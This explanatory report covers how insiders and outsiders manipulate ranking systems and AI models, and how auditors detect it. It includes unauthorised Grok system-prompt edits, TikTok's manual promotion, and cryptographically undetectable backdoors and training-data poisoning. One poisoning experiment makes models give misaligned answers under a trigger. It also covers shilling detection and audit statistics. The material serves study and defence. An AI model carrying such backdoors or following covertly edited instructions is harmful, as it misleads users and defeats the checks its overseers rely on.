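Someone with internal access to a ranking or screening system may be able to manipulate it by changing one number or one sentence, without using false data. Practice Fusion's opioid alert, for example, followed rules that staff had written by hand. An internal change usually leaves a record, but so do the many legitimate changes around it, so a manipulator can make the edit openly and give an innocent reason for it.

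### What an insider can alter

| What changes | Trace it leaves | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weight | An edited number in the version history, with a name and date | A test showed better engagement |
| Cut-off | An edited number, and a jump in the share of people who pass | Too many or too few were passing |
| Exception list | A new entry, sometimes in a database outside the code | Spam, safety or a court order |
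| Goal | A new term in the formula, or a new training run | A change in business strategy |
| System prompt | Edited text, if the company keeps old versions | Correcting a bad answer |
| Model file | A new file with a different checksum | A routine update |

Some companies, such as Instagram, use software to tune the weights automatically. An insider at such a company would change the metric that the software optimizes rather than the weights themselves, so a reviewer may find no weights edited by hand.

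A cut-off can disadvantage one group even if it is the same for everyone. Suppose two groups of applicants have average scores of 50 and 48, each with a standard deviation of 10. At a cut-off of 60, 15.9 per cent of the first group pass and 11.5 per cent of the second, so the second group's pass rate is 73 per cent of the first's. At a cut-off of 70, the rates are 2.3 and 1.4 per cent, and the ratio falls to 61 per cent. Someone who wanted fewer people from the second group could raise the cut-off for everyone and claim the change was needed to reduce the workload.

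Exception lists exempt particular accounts, pages or people from the usual rules. They have little effect on the results of accuracy tests. If a secret list changes the result for 200 people in a million, overall accuracy changes by at most 0.02 percentage points, and a random sample of 10,000 cases would include about two of those people.

Changing the system's goal can be just as hard to notice. For example, a shop might rank kettles by predicted customer satisfaction until someone adds the shop's commission to the formula with a weight of 0.3. A kettle with a predicted satisfaction of 0.70 and a commission of 5 per cent then scores 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.715. A kettle with 0.68 and 15 per cent scores 0.725 and ranks higher. If engineers then train the model itself on the new goal, the preference for higher commissions is spread across its internal weights and can't be found in any single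 one.

An edit to a system prompt takes effect at once, without any training. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reproduces several edits that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made to one prompt within a week. Users can't see such edits and may mistake their effects for traits of the underlying model.

### Grok's prompt on 14 May 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok answers people on X who tag it in a post. On Wednesday 14 May 2025, it began adding the debunked claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on other subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* describes a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics and got them, followed by a monologue about attacks on white farmers. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photo from a dog show and got an answer on the same theme, according to Euronews' *Why was Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok preoccupied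 with 'white genocide'?* (2025).

Users noticed within hours. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented the pattern that day and that two other outlets confirmed it. Most of the replies had disappeared by the afternoon, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Short Circuits With White Genocide Rants*. X and xAI did not immediately answer Axios's questions, according to its article *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025).

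xAI explained itself on Thursday evening, in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on the Wednesday, an unauthorised edit to the system prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI already required a code review for prompt changes, but the edit had bypassed it. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review. It also promised a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

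In its statement, xAI didn't name the person responsible, give the altered text or explain how the edit had avoided review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company also hadn't said what had happened to the staff involved. Grok's output attributed the edit to a "rogue employee", but this is poor evidence because chatbots can generate false claims.

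Golbeck thought that someone had hard-coded the response and mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended. A competent edit might have affected only questions about South Africa, where a slanted answer would look like any other. The incident shows that people quickly notice when a chatbot keeps changing the subject, but it provides little evidence about how soon they would notice slanted answers to the questions they asked. Edits that nobody noticed are also missing from the record of known incidents.

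An earlier, narrower edit to Grok's prompt, in February 2025, shielded Musk and Donald Trump from being named as leading sources of misinformation. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes a post in which an xAI engineer wrote that an employee had made the change without asking anyone. xAI removed the instructions, but in tests that April, Grok still didn't repeat its earlier criticism of the two men. The Decoder suspects that xAI was also using other controls, though a model update or different search results could also explain the test results.

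### Approved edits and published prompts

Edits that xAI approved also shifted Grok's answers. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions using xAI's prompts from different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July 2025, more than half the answers had moved to the right. About a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

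Fortune (2025) reported that one of Grok's new instructions concerned bias in the media and another was not to avoid "politically incorrect" views that it could substantiate. A version for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave more neutral answers, so the prompt probably caused much of the slant. But since the answers moved in both directions, a short instruction seems to be an imprecise way to control a model's politics.

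Publishing a prompt doesn't prove that the company is using it. On 7 July 2025, an update to other code restored some outdated instructions, and Grok posted antisemitic remarks. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said it had experimented with the instructions and traced the behaviour to a few lines. One line told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison found that this line appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts, which staff updated by hand.

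xAI still publishes prompts, which is more than some rivals do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no such disclosure by Google DeepMind or Meta for their leading models.

Outsiders can sometimes tell that a prompt has changed without seeing it. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) ask a chatbot the same general questions before and after a possible edit, convert the answers into vectors, and test whether the two sets differ by more than chance. The test flagged all 37 altered versions of Grok 4's real prompt and none of the 13 unaltered ones. It also flagged 185 of 186 cases in which a model was prompted to let a conspiracy theory influence its answers without mentioning the theory.

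The test needs answers from before the edit, and it would also flag an honest update. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran into similar limits when Grok's answers about abortion changed between two releases. Outsiders couldn't tell whether xAI had intended the change, and they could no longer query the older release.

### Reported boosts on X and TikTok

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. The following February, his post about the Super Bowl drew about 9 million views, compared with 29 million for one by President Biden. The newsletter Platformer reported that month that Twitter's engineers had then exempted Musk's posts from the usual filters and multiplied their scores by 1,000.

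Many users saw feeds full of Musk's posts that week, but the evidence for the multiplier comes from Platformer's inside sources. Musk called reports of an unusual boost incorrect and said that his likes and views over the previous six months, relative to his number of followers, disproved them. The code Twitter published that March included a label for posts written by Musk. Engineers said that the label was used only to collect statistics, and they removed it. The label showed that the system could identify his posts, but not that it promoted them.

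In a statistical study, Graham and Andrejevic, two media researchers in Australia, compared engagement with Musk's posts before and after 13 July 2024, the day Trump survived an assassination attempt and Musk endorsed him. Views per post rose by 138 per cent, likes by 186 per cent and reposts by 238 per cent, more than for the other prominent accounts they examined. They inferred that X might have changed its algorithm in Musk's favour.

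The date also weakens that inference, because public interest in Musk's politics would have risen sharply anyway. Likes and reposts grew more than views did, so his posts drew more engagement per view than before. Real interest could explain this, but so could an algorithm that began showing his posts to people more sympathetic to him. The researchers had no access to X's internal records, which French prosecutors have sought in their own inquiry.

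Manual promotion at TikTok is better documented, because the company acknowledged it. Forbes reported in January 2023 that staff could "heat" a chosen video to give it a set number of views. Heated videos made up 1 to 2 per cent of daily views, according to an internal document, and users saw no label on them. TikTok replied that it promoted some videos to diversify what people saw and to introduce celebrities and new creators. It said that only a few people could approve promotions in the United States, and that promoted videos made up about 0.002 per cent of videos in the feed there.

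Both figures could be right, since one counts views and the other counts videos. If they covered the same videos, the average heated video would have received 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video. The documents that Forbes saw also showed that employees had used the tool, which had a legitimate purpose, to heat their own accounts and those of people close to them. In one such case, an account received more than 3 million views as a result.

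### Backdoors from a supplier

A supplier could hide a backdoor in a model's weights, because the company that buys the model can read every weight without understanding what they do together. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm delivers an accurate model, then privately sells applicants a way to guarantee approval by making a tiny change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

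"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a supplier can add a backdoor to any model so that a customer who only submits inputs and reads the outputs has no efficient way to find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered model gives the answer the supplier wants when part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse.

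A customer who can read the weights has a much better chance of detecting a backdoor, because the weights contain the signature check, as *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out. But even full inspection fails for some simple networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights consists of random numbers that training doesn't change. The supplier runs the agreed training program on the agreed data but picks random numbers with a hidden pattern. No efficient test can then distinguish the altered model from one made with ordinary random numbers, provided that certain problems about lattices (grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe.

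The theorem establishes that some models, though not necessarily all, can carry a backdoor that no efficient test finds, even with full access to the weights. It doesn't establish that any product on sale has one. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, so a search with unlimited time might succeed. The theorem relies on a lattice assumption that is unproven but that newer encryption methods also rely on.

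The lattice backdoor is also less useful than it seemed, because someone without the key can efficiently do better than the key's owner, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Their own backdoor gives its owner a real advantage and works in deep networks, although the first layer must again be random and fixed. The owner can add a secret pattern to any input to produce a different input that the model treats as almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find such pairs.

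Most networks in use have no such layer. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) therefore worked with three standard types of image classifier in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. On a widely used set of small photos, their trigger succeeded more than 93 per cent of the time. Across nine combinations of model and data, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where guessing scores 0.

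The proof shows that no efficient test can distinguish the altered model from a copy of the clean model with random noise added to its weights. It does not cover comparisons with the clean model itself, so a buyer who had the original could detect the change by comparing the files. The altered models were also 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate, which a buyer might notice if the original's accuracy was public.

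### Backdoors planted through training data

A vendor who only labels data has less power than a supplier who can write the weights or choose the random numbers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a backdoor planted only through false labels can be reconstructed if it works reliably. Such a backdoor works only if training can teach the model the attacker's secret rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. Experiments on four language models were consistent with this result.

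The proof assumes that the defender has full access to the model and a representative set of labelled triggers. In practice, an attacker can make triggers rare, and a company that suspects nothing may have no examples to learn from.

The training data may not reveal the backdoor either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data can have little or no effect until someone adds clean data. In a harmless demonstration, a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and another copy of the model, trained on them, never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the trained copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never in response to the control prompts.

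Clarke and colleagues suggest that this happens because the name and the number task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so either could be the cue for German. The clean lists contain the task without the name, which makes the name the better predictor of German. Clean data on a different subject, such as general instructions, didn't produce the effect in this experiment. The same pattern appeared with harmful behaviour, where examples of cheating on tasks had little effect alone, but mixing them with clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under the trigger prompt from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent.

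Souly and colleagues had found that extra clean data did little to weaken a backdoor, but in this study it strengthened one. A company that tests each vendor's data separately could therefore approve a batch that becomes harmful in the final mixture. The language experiments used two small models and data that the researchers built for them, so the size of the risk for large commercial models is unknown. The attack also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, about 500 in one version of the German test.

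### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Testing may never settle whether a model has a backdoor, so some researchers try to disable backdoors without looking for them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds two numbers, x and y, but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. Instead of computing x + y directly, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 0.85³, or 61 per cent, of the time. That is worse than a single direct query, but the user can repeat the process with new random numbers and keep the most common answer. With 101 repetitions, the chance of an error falls to about 1 per cent, even for a pair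 of numbers that the program always adds incorrectly when queried directly.

A similar method works for a model if the true scores are close to a weighted sum of the features. The customer sends the model random cases and calculates the score for the real case from the answers. If a tax authority has bought a model that secretly flags certain people for investigation, this method keeps the model from receiving a listed person's own tax return, so it can't match the return to its secret list.

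The proofs cover only a few simple kinds of relationship, including weighted sums, polynomials and shallow decision trees. Their main strength is that they depend on how the world works, not on anything the supplier says about the model. But nobody has shown that an applicant's suitability for a job, or a reader's interest in a post, follows such a simple rule.

More general remedies are less dependable. Further training on clean data reduced the success of Choudhary and colleagues' backdoor in some tests but not consistently, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a supplier can build a network that standard further training doesn't change at all. Adding random noise to every input can block a trigger, but only if the noise is larger than the trigger's change to the input. A supplier who knows how much noise the customer uses can design a larger trigger. More noise also worsens the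 model's answers to inputs that contain no trigger.

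## How manipulation is detected

Most manipulation leaves more evidence than a well-made backdoor does. Fake accounts have to rate, click or follow something to change a ranking, and the platform records what they do. Its staff can examine accounts one at a time, search for groups that act together, or estimate how much fake activity would explain the data. Outsiders who suspect the platform itself of manipulation can usually examine only its outputs.

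### Odd ratings and close resemblances

One simple test is how far an account's ratings depart from everyone else's. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2015), in *Shilling Attacks Detection in Recommender Systems Based on Target Item Analysis*, use a measure called rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA):

RDMA = (1 / N) × Σ |r − r̄| / R

N is the number of items the user has rated. For each of them, r is the user's rating, r̄ is the item's average rating and R is the number of ratings it has. Dividing by R gives more weight to disagreement about items with few ratings, which are the easiest to promote.

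Suppose a genuine customer rates 20 products that have 500 ratings each, and differs from the average by 0.8 stars every time. The customer's RDMA is 0.8 / 500, or 0.0016. A fake account rates 19 such products, one star away from the average each time. It also gives five stars to an obscure product that ten customers had rated 2.0 on average. The fake rating raises that product's average to 2.27, so this rating adds 2.73 / 11 = 0.248 to the sum. Averaged over all 20 products, the fake account's RDMA is 0.0143, about nine times the customer's.

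If 20 fake accounts do the same thing, the obscure product has 30 ratings and its average rises to 4.0. The product then contributes only 0.033, and each fake account's RDMA falls to about 0.0036, roughly twice the customer's. RDMA is therefore better at finding one clumsy account than a large attack on an obscure item. A real customer who loved the obscure product would also get a high score.

Zhou and colleagues combine RDMA with the average correlation between a profile and the 20 profiles most similar to it. They expect fake profiles to have low correlations, because randomly chosen filler items don't match anybody's tastes. If more than six of the suspicious profiles give the same item the top rating, their method then flags every suspicious profile that did so. In the paper's worked example, this catches all the attackers and one genuine user who liked the target item.

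Principal component methods are based on the expectation that fake profiles resemble one another too closely. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which users' ratings vary most, such as from a preference for action films to a preference for romances. It then describes each user by a position along those directions instead of by thousands of separate ratings. Profiles made from one template have nearly the same position. The method in *Advancing Recommender Systems by mitigating Shilling attacks* (2024) flags a profile that correlates very strongly with many others. The threshold has to be high because a lower one would also catch genuine users. Zhang et al. (2013) point out in *Securing Recommender Systems Against Shilling Attacks* that a tight cluster may be a group of people with the same tastes.

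A detector can do well against one attack and fail against another, depending on how the attacker filled the fake profiles. *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors against five attacks on film ratings and other data. A method based on principal component analysis found between 0 and 5.7 per cent of the fake users. A supervised detector, which learns from labelled examples of real and fake users, found about 90 per cent. But a real platform has labels only for the fakes it has already caught, so a supervised detector may do worse against a new kind of attack.

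### Dense groups and shared timing

A platform can also draw its data as a graph, with users on one side, items on the other and a line for every review. Fifty fake accounts that all review the same ten products create 500 lines among 60 accounts and products, or 8.3 per member of the group. Genuine customers rarely have so many reviewed products in common.

Fraudar, a well-known detection algorithm, searches for the group with the highest score of this kind. It repeatedly removes the least suspicious user or product and recalculates the score until nothing is left, then reports the highest-scoring group it found. As *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) explains, fraudsters can't lower their score by also reviewing honest products. Those extra lines lead out of the group, so the 500 lines inside it still count in full.

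Camouflage can still cause false alarms. *BadLink* (2018) describes a test in which fake accounts wrote 15 reviews each and added random reviews of ordinary products as camouflage. Only 82 per cent of the accounts flagged by the detection method Fraudar were fake. The BadLink method, which also considers how likely each product was to get a review, found all the fakes with one false alarm. Every method tested had trouble when each fake account wrote only five reviews.

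Attackers can avoid detection more reliably by spreading the work over more accounts. If 500 accounts each review one of the same ten products, the group has about one line per member instead of 8.3. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) cites a campaign on the Chinese social network Weibo in which three million fake accounts followed 20 targets. Only 3.3 in every million possible links in the group existed, close to the figure for legitimate users. But this method requires far more accounts, so dense-group detection at least makes the attack more expensive.

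Some platforms' data can also show which accounts act together. *Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems* (2018) links accounts on Google's app store that have reviewed the same apps. An algorithm then cuts the network where the links are weakest, leaving closely linked groups of accounts that may each belong to one paid worker.

Timing provides separate evidence. If reviews of a product arrive evenly over 30 days, or 720 hours, two unconnected reviewers have a 1 in 720 chance of posting in the same hour. If both review the same three products, the chance that they post in the same hour each time is 1 in 373 million. The true odds are higher because real reviews bunch together after a sale or a television mention. An attacker can also spread the reviews over several weeks, but the attack then takes longer to have any effect, which gives the platform more time to find it.

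### Profiles written by language models

*SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM to detect fake users. A first filter selects users who closely resemble another user or who choose many unpopular items. The LLM then reads the titles and descriptions of everything each of these users chose and judges whether the choices look genuine. In tests on films, news and clothing, with one fake user for every 100 genuine ones, the system caught more than 99 per cent of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged between 0.07 and 0.5 per cent of genuine users. It did almost as well against two attacks it had not been trained on.

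No LLM wrote the fake profiles in those tests. An LLM can invent a customer with consistent tastes and choose items to match, which removes the inconsistency that SemanticShield relies on. In *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025), one supervised and one unsupervised detector both did worse against profiles of this kind than against any of the older attacks in the comparison. Most detectors of fake users use only ratings, so they would miss anything odd in the reviews.

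*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) reports a much larger fall. It measures five detectors by their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that are right. The detectors scored between 0.67 and 0.93 against two earlier attacks by LLM agents, but between 0.29 and 0.35 against a new attack in which the agents coordinate their behaviour. Using an LLM therefore doesn't by itself make fake accounts undetectable, and coordination seems to matter more.

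The size of that fall is hard to interpret. For one of the film data sets, the published figures imply that the detectors flagged more than half of the genuine users but only about a third of the fake ones. Against one of the earlier attacks, they flagged between 2 and 6 per cent of genuine users. It isn't clear why a better-disguised attack would make so many genuine users look suspicious, so the test may exaggerate how badly these detectors would do on a live platform.

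### Working backwards from the ratings

Simulation-based inference estimates what amount of malicious activity would best explain the observed data. Gambardella and colleagues wrote a program that simulates users rating films. Each user and film has a taste value between 0 and 1, and users give higher ratings to films whose value is close to their own. Some users are malicious and try to promote a target film.

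The researchers ran the program 100,000 times and gave each run a weight according to how well its ratings matched the real ones. The probability that a particular user is malicious is then

total weight of the runs in which that user is malicious / total weight of all runs

When the attacker didn't try to disguise themselves, the method identified both the attacker and the target with near certainty. When the attacker partly imitated an ordinary user, the method gave an 85 per cent probability that nobody was malicious and a 15 per cent probability to the real attacker, and it couldn't identify the target film. A platform that acted only on probabilities above 50 per cent would have missed this attacker, but it would have known that some doubt remained.

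The same program can estimate the damage a user does. Gambardella and colleagues "disarm" a user by running the simulation again without that user's ratings, then measure how much everyone's ratings change. This captures indirect effects, such as people watching a film only because fake ratings had raised it. In the simulations, attackers who shared a target changed the ratings more than attackers with different targets.

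The film site in this experiment was a simplified model with no personal recommendations, and the accuracy of the answers depends on the program's assumptions about how people behave. Scale is also an obstacle, because just 50 users form more than a million billion possible sets of culprits, and 100,000 random runs could try only a tiny fraction of them.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector with low error rates can still accuse mostly innocent people if manipulation is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 cases are manipulated, and a detector catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the clean ones. It flags 95 of the 100 manipulated cases and 198 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 95 of the 293 flags, about a third, are right. In general,

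share of flags that are right = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of cases that are manipulated, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of clean cases it wrongly flags. In this example, f would have to fall below 0.96 per cent for most flags to be right. If 10 per cent of cases were manipulated, the original detector's flags would be right 84 per cent of the time.

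Published detectors differ greatly on this measure. The table uses the average results that Li and colleagues report for MovieLens, with about 60 fake users among 6,040 genuine ones. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Genuine users flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect (principal components) | 21% | 16.8% | 1% |
| GAGE (clusters in a graph) | 40% | 24.9% | 2% |
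| CBS (spreads suspicion through the graph) | 95% | 1.6% | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B (general-purpose LLM) | 93% | 0.7% | 56% |
| SemanticShield (specially trained LLM) | 100% | 0.07% | 93% |

Tests with many fake users can make a detector look more reliable than it would be where fake users are rare. In a test by Wang and colleagues, about 90 per cent of the users flagged by the best supervised detector were fake, but their figures imply that nearly two-fifths of all users in the test were fake. If only 1 per cent had been fake, about one flag in seven would have been correct at the same error rates.

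When the detector in the 10,000-case example flags a seller, manipulation is possible but less likely than not, so the flag justifies an investigation but not closing the shop. Even if the flagged reviews are fake, the seller may not have bought them. A rival could have ordered them to get the seller punished, or the fake accounts could have reviewed the product only to look like ordinary customers.

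An applicant is in a weaker position, because an employer can reject a flagged application without disclosing the flag. The résumé detectors described earlier were right more often than in this example, and a recruiter can confirm hidden text by opening the file. A high similarity score is harder to confirm or rebut. A fair process would tell the accused what the evidence is and have a person review it before any penalty.

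A second check helps if it uses different evidence. Running the 293 flagged cases through another detector with the same error rates would leave about 90 manipulated cases and only 4 clean ones, so 96 per cent of the remaining flags would be right. This assumes that the two detectors' errors are unrelated. Two measures of similarity would probably both flag the same group of devoted fans, but a similarity measure and a check of payment records would be less likely to.

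### Checking the operator from outside

Outsiders who suspect the operator of manipulation can't see its records of users, so they have to collect their own data. One way is to have a program run several new accounts that behave identically except in one respect, such as which party's politicians they follow, and save what the platform shows each one. Because the auditor controls the accounts' behaviour, differences in the results are easier to explain. But new accounts lack the long histories of real users, and platforms try to remove accounts that software controls. An operator that recognised the test accounts could also show them an unmanipulated feed.

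Data donated by users avoids some of these problems. Volunteers install a browser extension that records their feeds, or download their own history and share it. These are real feeds shaped by years of use, but the volunteers may not be typical, and their feeds differ for many legitimate reasons.

For a search engine or chatbot, an auditor can send the same queries at regular intervals and compare the answers, as Kröger and Barkett did with altered versions of Grok's prompt. Each query needs several runs on each date, because many unchanged systems still give different answers to the same query. News and new web pages can also alter the results, so it helps to include queries on subjects the suspected change shouldn't affect.

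Auditors can compare a system's behaviour with its published code. Willison, for example, searched xAI's published prompts and found that they lacked an instruction the company said had been live. X's feed is harder to check, because outsiders don't have the final model and so can't recalculate a post's score. A simple rule is much easier to test. If a platform promises a feed with the newest posts first, one older post above a newer one shows that the feed has broken the rule.

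### How many observations an audit needs

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) proposes treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that the operator treats two groups equally, and asks whether the data would be surprising if that were true. Cen and Alur compare this to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. The threshold for "surprising" determines how often auditors will accuse an operator that has done nothing wrong.

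Small effects need a lot of data. To compare the averages of two groups, an auditor needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

observations in each group, where δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual observations vary. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false accusation to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

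Suppose an auditor scores feeds from 0 to 100 for how prominently they feature one company's products, and the scores have a standard deviation of 20.

| Difference to detect | Feeds needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 63 |
| 5 points | 251 |
| 2 points | 1,568 |
| 1 point | 6,272 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of feeds an audit needs. An audit with 600 feeds in each group would miss a one-point difference about 86 per cent of the time, so failing to find one would be only weak evidence that the operator was innocent.

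These numbers assume that every feed is independent. Feeds from the same account resemble one another, so another feed from that account adds less information than a feed from a new one. If each account supplies 100 feeds and the scores within an account have a correlation of 0.05, the auditor needs 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about six, times as many feeds. That is about 37,000 feeds from 373 accounts in each group.

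Auditors who test many outcomes need a stricter significance threshold. Someone who checks 20 unrelated brands at the 5 per cent level should expect, on average, one apparent case of favouritism even if the operator favours none of them.

Matched pairs can greatly reduce the noise. In the earlier example, a program secretly takes one point from one group of applicants, and the cut-off is 70. An auditor who compares the pass rates of real applicants would need about 13,000 from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the penalty. An auditor who can submit test résumés can send each one twice, changing only the detail that triggers the penalty. If the program shows its scores and always gives the same résumé the same score, the first pair would reveal the penalty.

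If the program shows only whether an applicant passed, the two versions of a résumé get different results only when the original scores less than a point above the cut-off. This happens for about one résumé in 200, so an auditor who tests about 610 pairs has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one pair with different results. Choosing résumés that score close to the cut-off would reduce the number needed. If an LLM does the scoring and its scores vary, the auditor would have to submit each version repeatedly. The method fails if the auditor doesn't think to vary the detail that affects the score.

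### What outputs can't show

Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should at least have black-box access, meaning they can send a system inputs of their choice and see the outputs. Black-box tests show the system's actual behaviour, which an auditor who reads only the code or training data has to infer, and they can include cases that haven't arisen yet. They also don't require a company to disclose its trade secrets, and the same test can work on different products.

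Other questions need more than outputs:

| Question | From outputs alone | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system treat matched cases differently? | Yes | – |
| Has its behaviour changed? | Yes, if someone saved earlier outputs | – |
| Did an edit, new data or a new model cause the change? | Rarely | Version history and release logs |
| Does a secret list exempt certain people? | Only if the auditor tests someone on it | The list itself |
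| Who ordered a change, and why? | No | Approvals, messages and contracts |
| Does the model contain a backdoor? | Not if it is well made | The weights, though even these may not reveal it |

Cen and Alur note that black-box audits can't show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Tests of Practice Fusion's pain alert, for example, could have shown which treatments it offered to which patients, but the evidence of why it offered them came from contracts and internal communications. Outsiders normally get such documents only through legal powers or a leak.

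With a copy of the model's weights, an auditor can run millions of tests without the operator noticing and choosing how to respond, and can see internal values such as the exact score behind a rejection. But a company could hand over a clean copy while running a different one. To rule that out, the auditor needs a trustworthy log of which version was live on each date, or has to send the same inputs to the copy and the live system and compare the results.

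## Defences that limit what an attacker can gain

Detectors miss some attackers and flag some innocent people, so researchers have also designed systems that limit the damage without identifying anyone. Several of these defences come with a mathematical guarantee, though each guarantee covers only certain kinds of harm. Providing the guarantee often makes recommendations slower or less personal for honest users.

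### Earning influence

One approach gives each new rater very little influence and adds more as the rater's past ratings prove useful. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, call their version the influence limiter. Suppose Bob rates a kettle, and his rating changes the system's prediction of what Alice will think of it. When Alice later rates the kettle herself, the system checks whether Bob's rating had moved the prediction towards her opinion or away from it. It credits or debits him, and then limits how much his next rating can worsen a prediction for her:

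largest harm allowed = net benefit so far + c / n

Here n is the number of fake accounts the platform wants to withstand, and c is the total prediction error it will accept from them. If n is 1,000 and c is 10, every account starts with an allowance of 0.01. An account that has reduced the error in Alice's predictions by 0.50 can increase it by at most 0.51 with its next rating. No account can do more than 0.01 of net harm, so 1,000 of them can do at most 10.

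The cap applies to the total across all items, so an attacker could rate many products honestly and use the credit to promote one bad kettle. Alice's predictions would be about as accurate overall as without the attacker, but the seller of a better kettle would lose a sale. Resnick and Sami also count only a rating's immediate effect on a prediction, not how it might mislead the system later.

The limiter ignores part of what honest newcomers contribute until they have built a track record. The information lost from each honest rater grows with the logarithm of n/c, so if c is 1, protecting against a million fake accounts instead of a thousand doubles the loss. Resnick and Sami proved that any recommender with the same guarantee must lose about this much in the worst case, so no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts.

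An attacker who knows the limiter's rule still can't exceed the cap. Many reputation systems have instead relied on keeping their algorithms secret. In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) compares this situation to cryptography before it had a formal theory.

### How far fake data can shift predictions

Yan and Van Roy (2018), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, proved a limit for a class of recommenders they call linear:

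distortion ≤ √(ln(1 / (1 − r)) / 2m)

Here r is the share of user profiles that are fake and m is the number of products the user has rated. Distortion is the typical change (the root mean square) in the system's predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1. If 10 per cent of the profiles are fake and the user has rated 22 products, distortion is at most √(0.105 / 44), or 0.049. If a system predicts only likes and dislikes, its accuracy can't fall by more than the distortion, so a system that is normally right 80 per cent of the time would still be right at least about 75 per cent of the time.

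| Share of profiles that are fake | Ratings needed to keep distortion below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 50% | 139 |

A linear recommender learns a blend of what it would learn from the real profiles alone and from the fake ones alone. When the fake profiles cause a wrong prediction, the user's own rating shows the error, and the system gives those profiles less weight for that user. Nearest-neighbour methods don't reliably make this correction, because a fake profile can copy a real one on every product except the targets and so remain just as similar to the user. In Yan and Van Roy's example, where half the profiles are fake, the distortion stays at about 0.24 however many products the user rates.

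They also tested three algorithms on Netflix ratings from 4,000 real users, adding fake profiles that made up between 10 and 50 per cent of the data. A linear algorithm and a nearly linear one stayed within the limit, while a nearest-neighbour algorithm far exceeded it. For users with long histories, the nearly linear algorithm was also the most accurate of the three, though none matched Netflix's own system.

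The guarantee applies to the average across products, but a seller usually cares about only one product. With 10 per cent fake profiles, if a user's other predictions didn't change, the formula would still allow a single prediction to move by 0.23, which is almost a full star on a five-star scale.

### Training that resists false data

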